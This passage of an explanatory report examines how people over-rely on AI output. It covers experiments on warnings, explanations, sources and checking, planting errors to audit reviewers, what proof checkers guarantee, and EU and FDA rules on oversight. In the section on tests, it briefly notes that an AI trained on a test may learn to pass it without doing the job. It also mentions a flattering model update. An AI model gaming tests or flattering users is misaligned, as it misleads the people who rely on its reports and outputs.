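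According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance most effectively. But no group differed reliably from the group with no prompt, and an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants linked the assumptions prompt to *less* accurate judgements. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so their opinion of a remedy is a poor guide to whether it works.

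In another experiment, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who may need the help most. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies have found that forcing functions make automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians.

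One response is to interrupt only people who show signs of over-reliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* suggests that software could watch for these signs, such as pasting whole sections without editing them. This sounds promising, but the study did not test any interruptions.

### Warnings and stated uncertainty

Bo and colleagues had participants answer questions, then gave them GPT-4o's advice in one of four forms. The control group saw ordinary advice. The second group also saw a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it, and the third saw the advice with the model's least certain words highlighted in red. The fourth saw hints that implied the answer without stating it. The table shows how often people followed LSAT advice that contradicted their first answer.

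| | Followed bad advice | Followed good advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary advice** | 56% | 66% |
| **Disclaimer** | 44% | 71% |
| **Highlighting** | 38% | 52% |
| **Hints only** | 37% | 58% |

Highlighting looks helpful here because half of the advice was bad. Suppose instead that the AI is right in 90 of every 100 such disagreements. At the rates in the table, highlighting would stop people from accepting about 2 wrong answers but make them reject about 13 right ones. It would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true of a drug dose but is unlikely for a restaurant recommendation.

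The drops in acceptance of good LSAT advice could be due to chance, but the same trade-off appeared in the study's other task, estimating how many beans were in a jar. Hints reduced the share of people who moved towards a bad estimate at all from 85% to 57%, but they also reduced the share who moved towards a good one from 91% to 67%. They also made people spend much longer on the advice.

The disclaimer did best on the LSAT questions, where it was the only change that reliably improved the ratio of good to bad advice that people followed. This result is fragile because Bo and colleagues compared this ratio 12 times across the LSAT and bean tasks, and only this comparison was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Blanchard and colleagues conclude from this study that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour.

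A disclaimer that appears on every answer also doesn't indicate which one to doubt. The traffic lights in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave physicians information about each case. But the same physicians also saw the model's overall accuracy, so the trial can't show how much the traffic lights helped.

There is less evidence on general AI literacy. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who had taken an AI literacy course were still susceptible to flawed advice, though the course may have helped.

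### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation could help people find an error or persuade them that there isn't one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

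In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who could not check an AI's answers. They showed high school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, each with the AI's answer. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of supporting text. One kind was the *reasoning trace*, the text the model produces while working towards its answer.

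| Study | What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kim and colleagues** | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| **Palod and colleagues** | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
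| | Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted Theta's bare wrong answers more often than its bare right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The two studies can therefore help compare kinds of support, but not estimate how often people accept wrong answers in general.

In both studies, an ordinary explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. This can still be worthwhile. If Theta had been right 90% of the time, explanations would have led people to accept about ten more right answers per 100 questions and only about 0.5 more wrong ones. Explanations are more dangerous where the AI is often wrong or a single error has very serious consequences.

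In the study by Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against were the only kind of support that clearly improved both figures, though summaries brought a smaller improvement. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance. This approach is worth testing in a larger trial, particularly because the explanations people found most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer were one-sided and had been written afterwards by another model.

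Sources did better than explanations in the study by Kim and colleagues, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source chose the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Even those who opened a source therefore accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The study's sources were real and mostly accurate, which users can't count on.

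Visible contradictions helped too. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. Still, software that highlights contradictions would give readers something specific to check, unlike a general warning.

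Explanations seem to work best when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when using them to verify the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This fits the earlier rule that a check is worthwhile only if the loss it prevents outweighs the effort it takes. Linking each claim in a contract summary to the relevant clause reduces that effort, but adding arguments for the summary's accuracy does not.

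The format of an AI's answer can matter as much as its content. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports on a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a format they knew well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

### Asking questions instead of giving answers

Most of these experiments took participants between 10 minutes and an hour, so they can't show whether people would still check after a month. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

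Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on the items that participants discussed. But on the new items they judged alone afterwards, they did 15.3 points worse in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of this decline came from failing to spot fake news.

The study had no group without a chatbot, so boredom or tiredness may explain some of the decline. Participants' accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, but this could be chance, so it isn't clear that they lost any lasting skill. They also had little reason to practise doubting this chatbot, because the researchers had already removed the news items it got wrong.

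When Rani and colleagues compared the conversations, they found that people whose chatbot asked more guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fake news alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), although they did slightly worse while using the chatbot. But people did worse alone if the chatbot had often asked how confident they were.

MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* takes this as a sign that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. That may be right, but the researchers had told the chatbot to persuade people, not to question them. The questions arose in only some conversations, perhaps because more thoughtful users prompted them. The researchers also examined many features, and the correlation only just passed the usual test for significance. To test whether the questions made the difference, an experiment would have to assign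 some people to a chatbot that asks questions and others to one that makes statements.

### Which remedies help when checking is rare?

Such remedies can disappoint because the rate of undetected errors is *p*(1 − *vd*), where *p* is the AI's error rate, *v* is the share of outputs people check, and *d* is the chance that a check catches an error. Warnings and forced answers mainly raise *v*. Explanations, sources and guiding questions are meant to raise *d*, though a persuasive explanation can lower both. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, and its users check 5% of its outputs and catch half of the errors in those, 9.75% of its outputs are still undetected errors.

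| What changes | *p* | *v* | *d* | Undetected errors per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 5% | 50% | 9.75 |
| Sources make checks more effective | 10% | 5% | 90% | 9.55 |
| Warnings double the amount of checking | 10% | 10% | 50% | 9.50 |
| The AI makes half as many errors | 5% | 5% | 50% | 4.88 |
| A program tests every output | 10% | 100% | 50% | 5.00 |

When people check only one output in 20, even perfect checks would let through 9.5 of every 10 errors. Halving the number of errors, or having a program run a mediocre test on every output, helps far more. Requiring users to give their own answer first could also raise *v* a lot because they can't skip the step, but they can type anything to get past it. Bainbridge noticed the same problem with operators who wrote down readings without taking them in.

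The formula leaves out right answers that the test rejects. A test that rejected half of all right answers would be useless even if it caught every wrong one.

### Tests and second readers

A program can run code against tests or check that every cited case exists, and its hundredth check is as thorough as its first. This raises *v* to 100%, but *d* depends on what the test covers. A citation search won't reveal that a brief misrepresents a real case, and content credentials won't show whether a file's content is true. An AI trained on a particular test may also learn to pass it without doing the job, so it is safer to keep some tests hidden.

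When no program can check the AI's answer, a second person can do the task without seeing it. In the meal experiment, on questions where the AI named the wrong ingredient, unaided people were right 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people who met an obstacle and 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. An independent reader would therefore have contradicted at least about half of the AI's errors, but would also have answered about half of these questions incorrectly.

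But unaided people were right only about 40% of the time on the questions the AI got right, so an independent reader would also have contradicted about 60% of its correct answers, and someone would have had to settle all those disagreements. Independent reading works much better when the readers are good at the task, as radiologists are. It also costs as much as doing the work again, so an organisation may afford it only for a random sample. That would catch few errors, but it would show how often the AI is wrong.

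Using a second AI to check the output is cheaper than using a person. It can catch careless errors, but it may make the same mistakes as the first AI if the two were trained on similar text.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airports add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tell screeners whether they spotted them. An organisation could do the same with AI output by planting known mistakes in the documents its staff review.

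Suppose an organization plants 50 errors in a month, and reviewers find 30 of them along with 12 real errors. They are catching about 60% of errors, so there were probably about 20 real ones, of which about 8 got through. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 46% to 74%, leaving between 4 and 14 real errors undetected. Even this range is far more informative than knowing only that reviewers found 12 real errors.

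Planting errors could also improve checking, because it makes errors more frequent and gives reviewers feedback. Feedback and payment together helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong answers.

If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate will make reviewers seem better than they are. The organisation must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before anyone relies on the documents. The method has worked with baggage, but it may not work as well with long reports, where real errors vary much more.

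### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. In a proof checker such as Lean, it works like this:

1. A person or an AI translates the claim into a formal language, using precise definitions.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof in the same language.
3. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If any step fails, it rejects the proof.

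If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. How long the proof is or how polished it looks makes no difference. In the formula, *v* is 100% and *d* is close to 100% for errors of reasoning.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. If the translation leaves out the word "positive", the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI could then disprove it in one line, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof, even though it doesn't apply to Fermat's theorem.

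A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean will accept the proof even though the theorem applies to nothing. Some of Lean's conventions are also surprising. For example, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a negative result, so 3 − 5 is 0. A proof may also rely on an extra axiom that assumes the hard part, or contain a placeholder for a missing step. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, which also reveals any placeholder, but someone has to check the list.

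A reader must therefore check the statement and the definitions behind it. These may fill one page when the proof fills a hundred, but checking them takes someone who understands the subject.

Engineers can use similar methods to prove that a program meets a formal specification, and they face the same problem if the specification is wrong.

### Making authors explain their work

A proof can be correct even if none of its named authors understands it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 to deal with this. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must include a video of an author explaining the work. Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and show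 the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

These rules make it harder to skip the check. An author who has to explain a proof on camera has a reason to read it first, and one whose name is public faces more embarrassment if it is wrong. The limit on submissions leaves each author fewer papers to check. Reviewers may still have much more to read. The conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as each of the two previous editions received.

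It is too early to know whether the videos will help. An author could read out an AI-written script, so a video is weaker evidence of understanding than answers to a reviewer's live questions would be.

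## What do current rules require before release?

The main AI rules in the European Union (EU) and the United States do not generally require anyone to show, before release, that users can catch a system's errors. Some require developers to make people aware of over-reliance or to give them the information they would need to check the system's output. In the United States, the most relevant agencies are the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes voluntary guidance.

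| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 | Must anyone show that users catch errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | Uses such as hiring and credit assessment | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not explicitly |
| **EU AI Act, general-purpose models** | Models such as those behind chatbots | In force | No |
| **FDA guidance on decision support** | Software that advises clinicians | In use, not binding | Only if the FDA asks |
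| **FDA review of medical devices** | Software with a medical purpose | In force | Partly, for some devices |
| **NIST guidance** | Generative AI | Voluntary | No |
| **Bills in Congress** | The most advanced models | Not law | Apparently not |

### The EU's rule on automation bias

The AI Act is strictest about *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses credit. It divides the duties between the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

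*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to stay aware that people may over-rely on the system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

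Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but people can be aware of a bias and still have it. The physicians in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate AI output, and flawed advice still misled them.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the deployer controls much of what causes it. Suppose an employer buys a program that ranks job applicants. The provider includes a warning about over-reliance and a button to override each ranking, but the employer gives one recruiter 400 applications a day, or 72 seconds for each. The provider may well have met the requirements of Article 14, even though the recruiter has no time to disagree with the program.

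The deployer has duties too. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains. This requirement should rule out an untrained recruiter, but it doesn't limit how many applications a recruiter can review per day.

Before release, the provider must assess the oversight measures and describe them in its technical documentation. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself. The Act doesn't mention testing a system on people, but a regulator could argue that this is the only way to know whether people can oversee it "effectively", and technical standards could make that requirement explicit.

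The EU AI Act comes closer to a real safeguard for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would catch 60% of false matches and they work independently, together they would catch 84%. If the second person just trusts the first, the figure stays at 60%. But the requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities, whose mistakes could do the most harm, where the law considers it disproportionate.

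### What providers must tell deployers, and from when

Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that state how accurate the system was in tests, describe foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and explain the oversight measures. The instructions give the deployer an estimate of an error rate they would otherwise have to guess, which is *p* in the formula for undetected errors. They need not include estimates of *v* or *d*, so the deployer still can't work out how many errors will go undetected.

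None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but an EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for these systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among them. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as toys, the duties will start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

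### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The delay doesn't affect the separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported this in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

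These powers are considerable, but their purpose isn't to prevent over-trust. Providers of general-purpose models must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms to the public. A voluntary code of practice names four in particular: chemical, biological and similar weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Plausible but wrong answers about tenancy law don't clearly fit any of these categories, even if millions of people believe them.

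Someone who consults a general chatbot at home therefore gets little help from either set of rules. The chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so Article 14 won't apply to it even after 2027. The Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, but knowing this doesn't help them judge whether its answers are right.

### Can the clinician review the reasons?

US law makes a clinician's ability to check software part of the test for whether the FDA regulates it. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from the rules for medical devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current reading of this exemption. Software is exempt if it meets four criteria:

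1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a recording of the heart's rhythm.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to them.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on these.

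The fourth criterion is about over-reliance. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unusual information about the patient. The agency warns against giving the clinician too much detail and suggests putting the information most important to the decision first.

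The FDA also considers how much time a clinician has to review a program's output. It gives the example of a program that estimates a patient's risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the program predicts longer-term risk, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. If it predicts risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device, because the clinician may have to act before they can consider the reasons for the prediction. Programs that raise an alarm about sepsis, as the Epic model did, are also devices under this guidance.

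This distinction is sensible, and it addresses automation bias more seriously than a general warning does. But a developer can usually claim the exemption without showing that clinicians catch errors. The FDA tells developers only that they "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. At the briefing recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), someone asked what evidence would be suitable. An official replied that the agency had no specific recommendations, though it might request information about such testing if it doubted that a product met the fourth criterion. He also confirmed that software built on a large language model can meet that criterion.

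Clinicians can also review a system's reasons and still judge them badly. The dermatology system CORA cited its medical sources, which is similar to the information the FDA wants clinicians to have. But most of the physicians who switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one had reviewed the basis for its recommendation, and it misled them.

The 2026 guidance also relaxed the third criterion. Software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list of options still fails it, but the FDA will no longer enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong suggestions more often when these came as a list of possible diagnoses, so the evidence doesn't clearly show that a single answer leads to more over-reliance than a list.

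### What medical devices have to show

Software that fails any of the criteria can be a device, and many devices need FDA clearance before release. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices. Developers got most of them authorised by showing that they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, which often requires tests of the software alone.

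For some software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, however, the FDA recommends a *reader study*, in which clinicians read the same images with and without the software. Among these rules, this is the closest to a test of whether users catch errors. It measures how well clinicians perform with the software, so it would reveal a product that makes them worse overall. But it could still miss over-reliance, because a large gain on the cases the software gets right can outweigh a loss on those it gets wrong.

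### Software for patients

Patients get no equivalent of the fourth criterion. Software that makes medical recommendations to patients or their carers fails the third criterion because it doesn't advise a professional, so the FDA counts it as a device. A stricter rule makes sense for patients, who are usually less able than clinicians to spot a mistake, but the FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk devices under other policies. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) also criticises the new guidance for not addressing consumer tools.

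General chatbots are the hardest products to classify. Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use, and a company can state that its chatbot is not meant for diagnosis. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* argues that such a statement may not be enough to keep ChatGPT Health from being classified as a device, because the FDA can also consider how customers use a product and how the company designed it. If that argument succeeded, OpenAI might have to provide much more evidence before release. For now, companies can offer general chatbots to people with headaches and rashes without first running a trial like the one by Bean and colleagues.

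UpDoc has gone through the process with a narrower product. In December 2025 it received clearance for what the company calls the first medical software with patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the software as a conversational program that follows a fixed medical protocol.

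The FDA is considering a more demanding approach that would rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It described this approach in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Tools for patients could receive a higher risk rating because patients may not recognise a wrong output, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Innolitics reports that adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice count as less directive.

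Developers would first test the finished product on benchmarks, then confirm that it works in realistic conditions. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared, lists automation bias among what the benchmarks might cover. For the second step, developers could have trained actors play patients. Actors would be more realistic than GPT-4o was in that role, but they know and rehearse their symptoms, so they might still do better than real patients.

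The agency is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because studies before release can bankrupt small companies. Monitoring can find problems that no earlier test would, but if it relied on patients' complaints, it would miss the errors they never notice. The paper's proposal to have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations would avoid this problem.

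None of this is policy yet, and the FDA has not said whether it would need new legal powers. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year. Covington (2026) warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that formal policy could take years, as it did after a similar 2019 paper on AI.

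### Voluntary guidance and the bills in Congress

Outside medicine, the main US guidance on over-reliance is voluntary. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists automation bias and over-reliance among the risks of generative AI. It suggests that organisations involve users in testing and evaluate whether those users understand where content came from, but it sets no level of performance that users should reach.

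The federal government has also taken an interest in the most advanced models. President Trump signed an executive order that creates a voluntary framework for evaluating them and giving the government early access, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would go further, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in other respects:

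- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create these powers without setting binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

A chatbot that people believe too readily would probably not count as a dangerous model under any of these proposals. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act could give developers a reason to prevent some mistakes, but it seems aimed at what a model does to others, not at what happens when a user acts on its bad advice.

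### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies on how governments use algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the policies make faulty systems seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person overseeing them. That person then gets the blame when something goes wrong, although someone else chose the system and set the workload.

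The evidence in earlier sections strongly supports the first criticism. The second is harder to test, because nobody knows how many of these systems governments would have rejected if they could not have promised human oversight. But the hiring example shows how it could happen. The employer can truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a recruiter makes every decision, even though this means very little in practice.

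One reply is that organisations can test oversight and design it better. Design can make a difference, as it did for the physicians who saw traffic-light indicators and other information about ChatGPT's reliability. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover the AI Act's oversight duties. A checklist is cheap but may show only that the stop button exists. An experiment with real overseers is more informative, but it costs more and its result may not hold in another workplace.

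Such an experiment does not have to be enormous. Suppose a regulator wants to be reasonably sure that overseers catch at least 80% of wrong outputs. If a provider plants 100 errors and the overseers catch 88, their true catch rate is probably between about 80% and 93%. The regulator would also have to limit how many correct outputs the overseers may reject, because otherwise they could pass by rejecting everything.

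Green would probably accept much of this reply, since he doesn't want governments simply to remove the human. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public review both. So the two sides disagree less about whether to test the oversight than about what to do until someone has tested it. Green would hold the system back, while under current rules an agency can often use it and rely on the overseer.

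A good result before release could still overstate how well overseers will do afterwards. Overseers in a trial know they are being watched, and they see far more errors than in a normal week. A regulator who wanted the 80% to hold in practice would have to make deployers keep planting errors after release, while staff handle their usual workload.

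## Which systems can be released without thorough evaluation?

A developer can reasonably release a system without thorough evaluation if users will notice most of its mistakes and the ones they miss do little lasting harm. Thorough evaluation means pre-release testing that covers the intended uses, the likely users and their ability to catch errors. An image generator for party invitations doesn't need it, but a chatbot that tells people whether to call an ambulance does. Many systems fall between these two, and people disagree about how much testing they need and who should do it.

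### Testing with users before release

Bean and colleagues want developers to test medical chatbots with people before release, because the models in their trial did far better alone than with users. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, make a similar case for generative AI in general. They cite a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of such systems considered how people interact with them.

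They add that even a test with users wouldn't show how false claims spread between people, so researchers also have to study the wider setting in which people use the system.

Weidinger and colleagues accept that no trial can cover every use of a general chatbot, because people use it for almost anything, so they want monitoring after release as well. They point out that even drug trials miss some side effects. For example, a US database of reported reactions helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could inflame the heart muscle, which led to a warning and a change in dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

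Someone who misses a tax deduction because of a chatbot's advice may never find out, whereas a teenager with chest pain sees a doctor, who can report the symptom. Such unnoticed errors are a good reason to test a system with users before releasing it.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also widen access gradually and learn from each step. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems only the developer can use to systems anyone can download in full. Staged release is one of the levels in between. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, while it and outside partners studied the risks.

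Companies still defend this approach, and OpenAI's plan to give some models to volunteers first is one version of it.

One weakness of staged release is that the developer may lose control of the stages. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on the company's servers, and planned to release the *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days. Once people have copied a model's weights, the company can no longer withdraw the model if it turns out to be faulty, as it could when the model ran only on its own servers.

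The other weakness of staged release is that the developer learns nothing from a stage unless someone looks for problems. Solaiman says that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A company that doubles its users every week and counts a week without complaints as a success learns little from each stage.

Defining release stages by who may use a system can also be misleading. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) distinguishes between making a system available and making it accessible. A model that requires $200,000 of hardware is available to everyone but accessible to few. If someone then builds a free app around it, millions of people without technical knowledge can use it, even though the developer has released nothing new. For over-trust, adding an easy interface may matter more than the original release, because it brings in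 users who are less able to check the output.

### Independent certification

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an independent body certify AI systems. It compares the AI market to the used-car market in a famous economic argument. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for a good one, so honest sellers have little reason to offer them. Likewise, a company that tests its AI carefully can't easily prove this to customers, and a careless competitor can advertise the same thing.

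They set five requirements for a certification scheme:

1. Its results must be comparable between systems.
2. It must evaluate the system as people actually use it, and keep doing so after release.
3. It must measure benefits as well as risks.
4. The certifier must have no conflict of interest with the AI industry.
5. Buyers must be able to understand the result and act on it.

None of the ten existing laws, standards and tools they reviewed required evidence that a system benefits anyone.

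Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that companies might lack the evidence a certifier needs. They reply that leading developers already run safety tests and keep records of incidents, so the lowest tier could rely mostly on these. The second is that some people might prefer laws to voluntary certificates. They reply that laws take years, and that certification can spread without legislation if large customers insist on it. This happened with SOC 2, an auditing standard for data security that business customers began to demand from their suppliers.

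The tests that companies already run mostly leave out users, so a certificate in the lowest tier could be weak evidence of whether people catch the system's errors. It might even make over-trust worse by giving users another reason not to check. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, and its users check 40% of its answers and catch 90% of the errors in those. About 3.2% of all its answers are then undetected errors. If a certificate leads users to check only 10% of answers, this rises to about 4.6%. The chatbot's error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 3.5% to offset this.

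A certificate that reported how many wrong answers people accept would avoid some of this trouble, but it would go out of date quickly because companies replace their models every few months.

### The case for releasing early

People who want to release systems early point out that delay can hurt people too. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, says the state has a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. Medical Economics (2026) reports that new patients in major US cities wait an average of about 26 days for an appointment, according to survey data cited by Doctronic, a company that sells AI prescription renewals. Someone who runs out of blood pressure medicine during that wait may go without it.

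They also argue that an imperfect system can still be better than what people would otherwise use, because the alternatives make mistakes too. Doctors miss diagnoses, and search engines did worse than chatbots in NPR's test of foreign propaganda. Solaiman emphasises that keeping a system closed concentrates power in a few companies and prevents outsiders from finding faults.

These are good arguments, but they depend on the system being beneficial. Suppose a new symptom adviser would prevent 100 serious mistakes a month if it works well and cause 100 if it works badly, and a two-month test could show which. If it has a 70% chance of working well, releasing it immediately prevents an average of 40 mistakes a month (70 prevented minus 30 caused). Testing it first prevents none for two months, but then an average of 70 a month, because the developer releases it only if it passes. In less than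 five months, testing first has prevented more mistakes in total. If the system has a 95% chance of working well, this takes more than three years.

This calculation assumes that nobody would discover a bad system after its release. If public use would expose it within two months, releasing immediately is better in both cases. So the disagreement is largely about how quickly real use reveals problems. OpenAI's flattering update was easy to notice, and users exposed it within days. Users would take much longer to expose an adviser that missed one heart attack in 50, because each would see only their own conversation and most would have no reason to doubt it.

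A system also has to be compared with what people would actually use without it. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people with chatbots chose the right action no more often than people who used whatever they normally would, so the participants would have lost very little if those chatbots had been delayed. Newer models may well help more, but a trial with a comparison group is also the best way to show that.

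### What should decide the matter

The evidence so far suggests five questions to ask about a system before deciding how much evaluation it needs.

A system needs less evaluation when its undetected errors would do little harm. A developer's tests, like a user's checks, should prevent enough harm to justify the time and money they take. It makes little sense, for example, to spend a year studying whether people can spot flaws in AI-written limericks.

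*Can the actual users check the output easily?* A lawyer can look up a cited case in a minute, but a patient can't examine their own retina to check a diagnosis. Being able to check only helps if people do it, and most readers of AI search summaries don't open the sources even though it takes one click.

If the harm from a system's mistakes can be undone, the developer can learn from those mistakes after release. For example, a programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file that an AI system has damaged. But a voter misled by an AI system can't cast or change a vote once the election is over.

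Users who bear the loss from an AI system's errors have some reason to check its outputs and can decide which risks to take, but a rejected job applicant never chose to rely on the employer's software.

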